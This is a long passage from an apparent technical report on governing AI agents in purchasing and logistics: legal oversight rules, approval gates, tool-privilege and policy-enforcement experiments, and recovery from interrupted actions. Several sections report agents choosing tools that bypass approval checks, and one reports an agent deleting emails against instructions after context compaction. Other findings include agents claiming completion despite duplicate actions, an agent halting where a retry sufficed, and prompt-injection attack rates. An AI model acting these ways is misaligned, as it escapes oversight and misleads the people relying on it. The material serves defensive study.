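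The ruling concerned two separate companies, so applying it to an agent and an analyst inside one bank is an inference, though a reasonable one. If analysts follow the agent's score almost every time, their approval may not count as a human decision. Non-binding guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities recommend that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Experiments can test whether such reviewers catch errors.

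### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build and run "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and halt it "in a safe state".

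Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, with the number of approval gates set in proportion to the risk. It does not require anyone to approve each action, except that two people must confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems. For an agent with write tools, the requirement to stop in a safe state is harder to meet. If someone presses stop just after the agent sends the scanner order, the order can be left without a saved number, as it can after a crash.

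Most of the agents discussed here fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Purchasing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), although a logistics agent that assigns work to drivers according to their individual behaviour could be. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High-risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines apply this exemption only if fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. A bank that used one score both to detect fraud and to set credit limits could not rely on it. The exemption covers only the Act's high-risk rules, so Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

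The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

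### Orders placed by software

For purchasing, the main legal question is whether the firm must honour its agent's orders. If the agent orders 400 scanners when the warehouse wanted 40, a firm in the United States may well be bound by the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

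The uniform act lets a party undo a mistaken transaction only if that party is an individual who made the mistake while dealing with someone else's software and had no chance to correct it. A firm whose own agent made the mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The firm's $10,000 approval limit may not help either, since the vendor probably doesn't know about it. The harness therefore has to enforce the limit before the order is sent.

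The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user could not reasonably have expected. For example, a vendor who receives an order for 40,000 scanners from a firm with 60 employees would have reason for doubt, though an order for 400 might look normal.

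Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, only contracting officers can enter into contracts for the government, and only within the authority delegated to them, though agencies can delegate small purchases to cardholders. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone dealing with the government bears the risk that its representative lacks authority. A vendor that fills an agent's unauthorised order for a federal agency may therefore go unpaid unless an authorised official later ratifies it, whereas a private firm may have to pay for its agent's unauthorised order. In federal purchasing, an agent can compare quotes and draft the order, but a specific official whose authority covers the amount needs to approve it, and the task should not count as complete until that official has done so.

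### Official advice on checkpoints

Where no statute applies, companies can consult official guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to set approval gates, which it calls checkpoints, particularly for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones such as payments. The cost formula would also support gates for these actions.

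The framework also recommends a checkpoint when the agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its task. A dollar limit or a confidence threshold would not catch a purchasing agent that starts reading payroll records, because the agent may be fully confident and may not have spent anything. This trigger requires a record of what the agent normally does. The framework also advises companies to check over time whether their human oversight still works, because reviewers can come to trust an agent that has usually been right.

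In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority updated its guidance on agentic products that may be providing regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026). A technology company whose agent moves customers' money may need the regulator's authorisation before it can offer the service, even if it has built in approval gates.

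## Experiments on which tools an agent may call

An agent that uses only permitted tools may still pick a more powerful one than the task needs. Several experiments measure how often this happens and what changes when software removes tools or blocks calls.

### How often agents pick a more powerful tool than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in business, coding, databases, education, government, healthcare, infrastructure and media. Each task offers three ordinary tools with narrow permissions and three powerful tools with broader access or fewer checks. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, which notifies people and keeps a log. A powerful tool writes directly to the employee database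 and skips those steps.

Any of the six tools can finish the task alone, so the agent never needs a powerful one. Two language models checked this for every task, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases. The difficulty is that the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", although a second call works. Powerful tools work on the first call. The main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent uses a powerful tool within five turns, before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

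Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B (a small open model), 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models were most likely to choose tools that gave them administrator rights or bypassed an approval step. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 tasks after one tool had failed and in 35 tasks after two had failed.

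Every ordinary tool fails once in these tests, so the figures do not show what agents do when nothing goes wrong. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the tasks on eight models and also ran the three smallest without tool failures. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks, compared with 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed once, so it mostly chose powerful tools in reaction to errors.

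In the scanner purchase, the purchasing system might be down for a minute when the agent tries to create the order. If the agent also has a tool for writing to the purchasing database, it may use that instead and skip the $10,000 check.

### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues instructed agents to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same permission level after a failure. They found that this instruction helped, but less after repeated errors. Parkinson and colleagues compared it with labels at the end of each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model.

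| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Privilege labels halved the benchmark's main measure but barely changed how often the model eventually used a powerful tool. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then moved to a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction had a larger effect because it included a direction to retry. As a control, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the privilege labels with response times. This did not reduce early use of powerful tools on any of the eight models, and it raised early use from 18.6% to 30.7% on DeepSeek-v3.2,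 so the content of the labels mattered.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks without the instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but a person would take over a purchase that needed only a second attempt. The instruction raised completion to 32.0%. A harness could also retry temporary errors itself, as long as a retry cannot create a second order.

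Training can also help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,994 example runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with ordinary tools and penalized premature use of powerful ones. The rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in general knowledge and mathematics scores. But in both the training tasks and the test, a failure was followed by a success, so the model may partly have learned that a second call works. Training models to refuse harmful requests lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% on one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% on another.

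Neither study tested the strongest models available in December 2026. When given both an instruction and labels, the tested models still used powerful tools too often for a firm to rely on these measures to protect an $18,000 order.

### Long lists of tools

A model can choose only from tools that the harness describes to it. Each description includes the tool's name, purpose and arguments, and usually stays in the model's context, the text the model can consider at once. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the full set of tool descriptions at PayPal takes 140,200 tokens (words or parts of words), or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context. That leaves less room for the request, the policy and earlier results.

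A long list of tools can also lead the model to choose the wrong one, especially when several have similar names. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell as catalogues grew or gained similar tools. One of these studies used catalogues ranging from a single tool to 11,100.

In *The 99% Success Paradox*, Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model that was classifying documents 100 retrieved documents instead of 10. Accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each figure is based on 50 queries. The task involved no tools, so the results are relevant to this problem only by analogy.

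The argument about tools is a calculation that assumes 4 of 58 tools suit a task. Five tools picked at random would include a suitable one 31% of the time, so a search that always finds one improves on chance. Showing the model all 58 also guarantees that a suitable tool is present, but the model must then choose among all of them. The calculation does not show how often it would choose wrongly.

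A harness can save space by searching the catalogue on demand and showing the model only a few matches. In an example that Repantis and colleagues take from Anthropic, 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens, so five of average length would use about 5,000. These sources do not measure how much accuracy the strongest 2026 models lose over long lists, or how much on-demand search restores. Search also adds a risk, because the agent cannot use a tool that the search misses. The scanner agent needs only about six tools, so a short fixed list avoids the problems of both long lists and search.

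### Removing tools, splitting them and limiting their arguments

Leaving out a tool, such as one that writes directly to the purchasing database, prevents the agent from calling it, however the model behaves. A firm could go further and provide only read tools, but a person would then have to place every order.

Choosing a different set of tools for each task is riskier. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a filter that does this on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the files and messages an agent reads. The filter cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8%. But it sometimes removed a tool that the task needed, so the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present fell from 79.2% to 58.3%.

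Splitting a tool lets the firm restrict one part and leave the rest available. The scanner agent could have "draft order" and "issue order" instead of "create purchase order". It can then prepare the $18,000 draft without committing the firm, and the harness enables "issue order" only after the manager approves. The harness must also lock the draft on approval, or the agent could then change 40 scanners to 400. If the firm reserves "issue order" for people, even a $200 order has to wait for someone to issue it.

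The harness can also limit a tool's arguments, for example by rejecting a total above $10,000 or a vendor outside the approved list. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) examined how many rules software could check this way in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Software could check 14 of 43 airline rules, none of 28 retail rules and 1 of 50 telecom rules from a call's arguments alone. The airline's booking tool receives the whole reservation as arguments, while the retail tools mostly receive an order number, so software has to look up the rest.

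The same is true of the scanner order. The harness can check "Create purchase order" directly because the call contains the vendor, quantity and price, but it must read the draft before checking "Issue order 5071", which contains only a number. To catch a split order, the harness must also look up recent orders.

It also matters where a limit comes from. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, which uses a language model to write limits for each request. Attacks still succeeded in 5.6% of runs, mostly on requests that do not name the recipient's account, such as "pay the bill, like last month". The supervisor's request for scanners may not name a vendor either, so the limit should come from the firm's contract or vendor list.

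Yu and colleagues' own banking rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone the user already knew. An approved-vendor list has the same weakness because it stops orders to unknown firms but allows unwanted orders to familiar ones.

### Checking a written policy before each call

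Firms have purchasing policies in ordinary language, and translating each sentence into software takes work. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS to automate much of this work. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules using conditions that people defined in advance. Other software removes rules that cannot work and keeps those that most of the readings support. NOMOS then checks each tool call in a few microseconds, without a language model.

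The removal step matters because the proposed rules contained serious mistakes. The model turned a sentence telling agents to identify the customer before acting into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers. A similar mistake for the scanners would be a rule to confirm the budget before using any purchasing tool, which would block the budget lookup itself. In a test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

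For the scanner order, the firm could set NOMOS to block "create purchase order" until the manager has approved the vendor, quantity and price. NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so a claim by the agent that "the manager approved" would have no effect. Each approval is used up when the agent attempts the action, so one approval cannot cover two scanner orders, but the agent also needs a new approval to retry after a failed attempt.

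Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, and counted violations using a separate set of handwritten rules. With NOMOS, the share of write calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The rates without NOMOS depend on a strict reading in which every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline rate without NOMOS is 36.8%.

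With NOMOS, the airline agent also made only a third as many changes, 116 instead of 353, but its chance of succeeding in all four attempts rose from 21.2% to 34.4%. In retail, that chance fell from 24.6% to 22.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Just over half of the remaining retail violations involved two rules that NOMOS had not extracted from the policy, so someone still has to compare the finished rules with the original text.

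Some policies also govern the order of steps between write calls. In the telecom tasks, an agent must diagnose a phone problem, ask the customer to change a setting and then check whether the change worked. More than half of the telecom rules depend on such an order, compared with 2 of 43 in the airline policy and 1 of 28 in the retail policy. A check that runs only before a write call can catch a missing step too late, or never run.

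Kang and colleagues designed PolicyGuide for these cases. A language model first turns the policy into a chart of required steps. After each customer message, a second model checks which steps are supported by evidence and gives the agent its next instruction. For the scanners, the chart would require a stock check, a contract price, a budget check and the manager's approval before the order, followed by a lookup to confirm that the order exists.

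With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, PolicyGuide raised the average chance of succeeding in all four attempts from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the figure rose from 19% to 61%. The airline figure rose from 46% to 62%, but the retail change, from 60% to 61%, was not statistically significant. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the full system scored 67.5%, compared with 32.5% when the agent had the chart in its instructions but no second model. PolicyGuide also reduced successful manipulation by dishonest callers from 20.0% to 8.7% of attempts.

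PolicyGuide is better at guiding an agent than at stopping it. It blocks the first unauthorized write call and gives the agent a correction, but then allows further calls until the customer's next message. An agent that immediately repeats the $18,000 order could therefore place it without approval. A firm could use PolicyGuide to guide the steps and a fixed software check to enforce approval.

### What restriction costs

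A rule that protects one kind of work can make another almost impossible. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and enforced the policies with NOMOS. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed its tasks when not under attack.

| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with NOMOS |
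|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% and 3.6% | 75.0% and 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% and 0.0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% and 0.0% | 87.5% and 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5% and 0.0% | 90.5% and 14.3% |

The losses in travel and banking were within the margin of error, but those in office work and Slack were not, mainly because ordinary office and Slack tasks often require the agent to act on a name, address or file it finds while reading. The rules block such actions because planted instructions also rely on the agent acting on what it reads. If a supervisor asks the agent to buy from the cheapest vendor in an attached file, a rule that the supervisor must name the vendor would block the order. A rule that the vendor must have a contract would allow the order if the cheapest vendor had one.

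A rule can also be broader than the policy it enforces. In the airline tasks, NOMOS blocked some permitted cabin upgrades because its rule covered every change to a basic-economy booking. The catalogue rule that blocks a legitimate emergency purchase is too broad in the same way.

Each blocked task has to end some other way, often with a handoff to a person. If a person handled every office task lost to these rules at $12 each, the net loss of 22.5 percentage points would cost the firm $2,700 per 1,000 tasks. The agent also has to recognize when to stop. In two office runs with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, NOMOS refused a total of 82 write calls before the conversations exceeded the model's context window. Handing off each task after three refusals would have ended those runs much sooner.

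Extra guidance can also send tasks to people at the wrong time. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failed telecom runs that used PolicyGuide. In ten, the verifier transferred the customer to a person too early, and in eight, the agent skipped a required transfer. PolicyGuide also made tasks more than five times slower and added $0.34 to $0.56 in model fees per task.

### How real access systems differ

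Each tool in ToolPrivBench has one clear purpose, but agents that use business software often have more general tools. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent with 21 tools for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 finance and operations software. Thirteen operate the screens, for example by setting fields and clicking buttons, and six find or change records, including general create, update and delete operations. Removing an "issue order" tool from such an agent doesn't stop it from issuing orders if it can still click the button that issues them. The harness therefore has to check which button, record and values each call involves.

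The privilege labels in Parkinson and colleagues' study were also unusually clear, since their cost scores separated ordinary from powerful tools in every task. A language model drafted the labels, and an independent reviewer agreed with 82% of the privilege classes in a sample. Most of the effect remained when the researchers randomly changed 30% of the scores, but they tested this on only two small models. In a firm, the right label for a tool may depend on whose account the agent uses. An "update order" tool, for example, has far more power with a purchasing director's account than with a warehouse supervisor's.

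ToolPrivBench deliberately excludes errors such as "permission denied", so it does not show whether an agent that reaches a real access limit stops, asks for permission or looks for a way around it. Its short simulated tasks also do not include permissions that change while an order waits overnight. The manager could lose the authority to approve scanner purchases before the agent resumes, so the harness has to check that authority again before it issues the order.

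## Experiments that interrupt agents: saved state and repeated actions

An interruption during a single tool call can also leave its result unclear. If the connection drops while an agent is booking a truck, the agent may be unable to tell whether the booking exists. Its safe next steps depend on how the carrier's system handles repeated requests and on what the harness saved before the call.

### One truck booking and a lost connection

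A shipper's agent needs a truck on Tuesday to take 12 pallets from a warehouse to a shop. It sends a booking for $900 to the carrier's system, and after 30 seconds the connection times out. From the agent's side, these three situations look the same:

- The carrier never received the request.
- The carrier booked the truck, but the network lost the reply.
- The request is still waiting inside the carrier's system, which will book the truck a minute or two later.

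The table shows how many trucks the shipper ends up with.

| What the agent does | Request never arrived | Reply lost | Request still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the booking again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks for the booking, and sends it again if none appears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends the booking again with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the agent sends with a request so that the receiver carries out the request only once. When the same key arrives again, the carrier returns the original booking number instead of booking another truck. The original request must include the key, because a key added only to the retry matches nothing. The key also does not help if the agent gives up without retrying. The pallets may then stay in the warehouse, or a driver may arrive unexpectedly if the first request went through.

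With a key, the agent can still look for the booking first. If it finds nothing, it can safely send the same request again.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking whether a request went through is not enough to ensure that it is carried out exactly once. If a request for a truck never arrives, the agent must resend it at some point, say after ten minutes. But if the original request is only delayed, and for longer than ten minutes, the agent sees the same thing as if it had never arrived, so it resends the request and books two trucks. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay. It can then wait that long, plus the time a new booking takes to show up in a search, before it checks.

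The network can also deliver a request twice even though the agent receives an ordinary success message. The agent then has no reason to check for a duplicate, so only a key on the original request prevents a second truck booking.

### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software releases. The test software interrupted a chosen write call, then checked a record of every action that took effect against what the task required. It counted an extra action as a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it.

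Of the eleven kinds of write call that needed idempotency keys, only two accepted them. Li then reran the tests with keys available on every such call. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate across Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash combined.

| Fault | Few calls accept keys | All calls accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Action took effect, but the request timed out | 9% | 4% |
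| Action took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When a check could show whether an action had gone through, whether the agent repeated it depended mostly on the model. The six strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of actions whose reply went missing, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated 18%. When the request was still in progress, the same six models duplicated it in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

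For faults that a check could resolve, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. For the other faults, the tool contract accounted for 81%. The contract is what a service guarantees about its tools, such as whether it accepts keys and how soon a new record becomes visible. Differences between harnesses accounted for 3% or less, though Li compared only three commercial harnesses and a minimal one.

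Automatic retries by the harness can still do damage. When Li added ordinary retries that the model could not see, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

A lookup that updates slowly can lead to more duplicate writes than having no lookup. The strongest models duplicated 31% of faulty writes on services with delayed lookups, but only 13% on services with no lookup, where they asked a simulated operator in 87% of cases. Adding a safety check described as verifying every retry had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. The model asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate on in-flight requests rose from 50% to 71%.

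Waiting works if the carrier guarantees a short maximum delay. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, a rule that waited 120 seconds before checking gave the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run lasted 50 minutes. With keys on every call, agents succeeded in 92% of runs, which took less than a minute on average.

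In Li's tests of late requests, no retry that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that wording can cause such a mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna was given a valid key and an extra one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. It is safer for the harness to create the key, save it and attach it to every retry.

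Li's tasks also ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of runs with a duplicate, so people reading their final messages would rarely have noticed the duplicates.

### Finding out what happened

An idempotency key can prevent an agent from booking a second truck, but the agent may still not know that the first one is booked. If it never receives the booking number, nobody may have the pallets ready when the driver arrives.

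*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separates these two problems. Xu replayed 96 saved model responses through different versions of a harness while stopping processes, dropping replies and sending requests twice, and used a separate record to count the actions that took effect. Three simpler versions each repeated an action in 117 of 200 comparable trials with crashes or repeated requests, while the full version repeated none.

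The full version saved a record before sending each action, attached a key, and queried the receiving system after a crash. A version without the query also made no duplicates, but it could not determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 trials where the harness crashed after an action took effect. The full version could determine this in all 100 trials.

A conditional write can also prevent duplicates. In Xu's tests with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but never repeated a change of case status, because the database accepted that change only if the case still had its old status. A purchasing system could similarly accept "issue order 5071" only while the order is a draft. A new truck booking has no earlier status to check, so it needs a key.

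The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action complete without saved evidence. When Xu made evidence saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, including some that had already taken effect.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small open models choose the next step when recovering an interrupted task. The models could query, wait, retry, reverse an action or hand off the task. They saw only the evidence in one condition, and also a recommendation from planning software in the other. A task counted as complete only if the available evidence proved that the goal had been met and that no late request could undo it.

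The models completed 30 of 58 tasks with recommendations and 9 without them. In both conditions, other software blocked unsafe steps before they ran, rejecting 123 proposals with recommendations and 317 without.

A firm may not need the planner. In a separate test with no language model, fixed rules for checking, waiting, retrying and handing off completed 28 of 37 cases, as many as the planner. The rules took 0.14 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 9.5 seconds for the planner. Both had a list of every way each service could behave, which few companies have for their carriers.

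In some cases, the keys had expired. Suppose the carrier remembers keys for 24 hours and the agent restarts after a weekend. The old key no longer prevents a duplicate booking, so the agent must find out what happened before it books again. If it cannot, Zhu and colleagues recommend a handoff that lists the requests sent, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the permitted next steps. For the truck, the handoff would include the time of the request, its key and a warning not to book again until the carrier confirms that no request is pending.

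### Cancelling a booking does not erase it

Some failures happen after earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the agent books the truck and reserves a loading dock, then learns that the shop cannot receive the pallets on Tuesday. It needs to release the dock and cancel the truck. These are compensating actions, new actions that offset earlier ones the agent cannot erase. A saga is a long process split into smaller steps, each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

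Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built software that logs each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. If a call fails, the software retries temporary errors and then looks for another tool that could do the job. If both fail, it works back through the log and compensates for the completed calls. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, or a language model can work out the pairs.

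Perera and colleagues added failures to τ²-bench and ran each problem three times. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 82% for an ordinary agent to 97% with RAC on airline tasks, and from 45% to 99% on telecom tasks. Correctly declining a task also counted as success.

One harder test required flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, which plans the steps and the actions that would undo them in advance, succeeded once, although Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code. The ordinary agent failed every time. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that neither a log nor a stronger model guarantees that an agent will undo its actions correctly.

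When RAC cannot find a compensating action for a tool, it also treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous in purchasing and logistics. For example, an email telling the shop to expect a delivery has no compensating action, but people may already have acted on it. The harness should treat an unknown write tool as irreversible until someone classifies it.

Even a successful cancellation does not undo every effect of a booking. The carrier may charge a fee or have turned down another customer, and the driver may already be on the way. The shipper's records should therefore show the booking, the cancellation and any remaining charge. The cancellation request can also time out, in which case the agent has to check whether it went through. If an earlier booking request is still being processed, a new booking may appear after the agent has cancelled the one it knew about.

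### What must survive a restart

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a task's progress from which the harness can restart. If the latest checkpoint was saved before the agent booked the truck, the agent may book again after a restart. The harness should therefore save the key before it sends the request. Xu's harness calculates the key from the action's identifier and contents, so the same action gets the same key after a restart.

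*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, counts permissions, open commitments and external effects as state, along with ordinary memories. For the truck, the saved record needs at least the following.

| What to save | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of actions | The key, then the carrier's booking number | Booking twice or cancelling the wrong truck |
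| The approval and what it covered | One truck on Tuesday from this carrier, for up to $900 | Using the approval for another booking |
| Pending replies | Booking sent at 14:02, no answer yet | Treating silence as failure |
| Deadlines | When the key expires, free cancellation ends and loading must start | Retrying or cancelling too late |
| Version of the record read | Version 7 of the shipment, with 12 pallets | Booking a truck that is too small after the shipment grows to 20 pallets |

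Someone else may change the shipment while the agent is working, so the harness checks that the shipment is still at version 7 before it sends the booking. If the shipment is now at version 8, the agent has to read it again and reconsider the size of the truck.

### Why a chat transcript is a poor store

The conversation may contain all these facts, but the model may not keep seeing them. When a conversation approaches the limit of the model's context, many harnesses replace it with a summary, which is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the full history can stay in storage while facts left out of the summary no longer reach the model. Summarizing is difficult, according to *KVMem* (2026), because each detail must be kept or dropped before anyone knows which later step will need it. A booking number in an old tool result may look unimportant until the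 agent has to cancel the booking.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. After compaction, a message asked the agent to continue but did not authorize deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

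In wider tests of chats, tool use and research, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. When separate software extracted the instructions and added them to the summary, more than 90% were kept. The inbox agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model much less capable than the strongest ones of December 2026, and many of the other long histories were made by joining unrelated conversations.

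*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming and research tasks. For those two models, earlier and more frequent compaction made little difference to task scores, because the agents could reread their own files. But the programming task had three rules against cheating that appeared only in the conversation, and about one of them was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

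Salle and colleagues also found that, in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Compaction could similarly preserve a shipping agent's goal of getting a truck on Tuesday but drop the instruction not to book again until the carrier replies. The harness should store that rule and enforce it before each write call.

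Keeping the whole transcript does not solve the problem either. *AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that had to revise software-release plans over three stages, each in a new session. The paper's system stored numbered versions of the task's accepted facts and checked results before saving them. It succeeded in 14 of 15 runs. Replaying the full history succeeded in 2, and rereading the original material or using a text summary never succeeded.

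The model also scored 0 of 15 when given a plain structured file of the earlier decisions. The full system used a different sequence of steps and gave the model different information, so the experiment cannot show which part helped. It suggests that putting the truck's details in a file is not enough, and that the harness must also control who updates the file and what each step receives.

### Approvals that no longer fit

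An approval can go out of date while a task waits. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a shared spending budget. Suppose the scanner budget has $20,000 left when the manager starts reviewing the $18,000 order. Before the manager approves it, another agent spends $5,000 from the same budget. The order has not changed, but it now exceeds the remaining $15,000. The harness must either check the budget again before it places the order or reserve $18,000 while the manager decides.

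Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published security faults of this general kind, all since repaired, in three agent products already in use. In 12, the approval did not cover what the software did. In the other five, the approval could still be used after the facts behind it had changed.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested EffectMatch, a system that ties each approval to one use, the current state of the task and an exact result. In one example, the agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid. If the firm blocks the vendor before the agent acts, EffectMatch rejects the approval. If the database would also send a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch detects the extra change and cancels the whole update before it becomes permanent.

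Zhang and colleagues specified the correct results of 12 simulated shopping, support and travel tasks in advance, then introduced missing, duplicate or altered changes. The EffectMatch system accepted all 36 normal runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. A simpler system that cancelled changes only after a tool error accepted all 117 of the wrong runs. When the researchers stopped tying each approval to one particular use of an action, EffectMatch accepted all 45 runs in which the approval belonged to a different use of the same action.

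The restart tests show a drawback of this protection. In 90 runs, the process stopped after saving the correct result but before recording that the action was complete. New processes blocked all 90 runs from continuing because nothing confirmed that the earlier work had finished. This is safer than repeating a payment, but a person or another program has to compare the records before work can resume.

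EffectMatch can cancel a wrong change before it takes effect only if it controls the database or the receiving system offers a draft stage. It cannot hold an ordinary carrier's booking for inspection, so it can check the booking and stop later steps only after the carrier has reserved the truck. Someone must also specify the correct result before the agent acts, which is easier for a standard order than for a task with many acceptable results.

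### How closely these faults resemble real ones

The experiments measure what happens once a fault occurs, not how often faults occur. Li chose the range of delays, Zhu and colleagues chose how likely each fault was, and Xu tested 24 constructed cases on single computers. If a firm books 10,000 trucks a month and one request in 1,000 times out while still in progress, it has ten such cases a month. At the 56% rate that Li measured for the strongest models, five or six of them would end in duplicate bookings. The firm would have to get its actual rate of such timeouts from its own logs.

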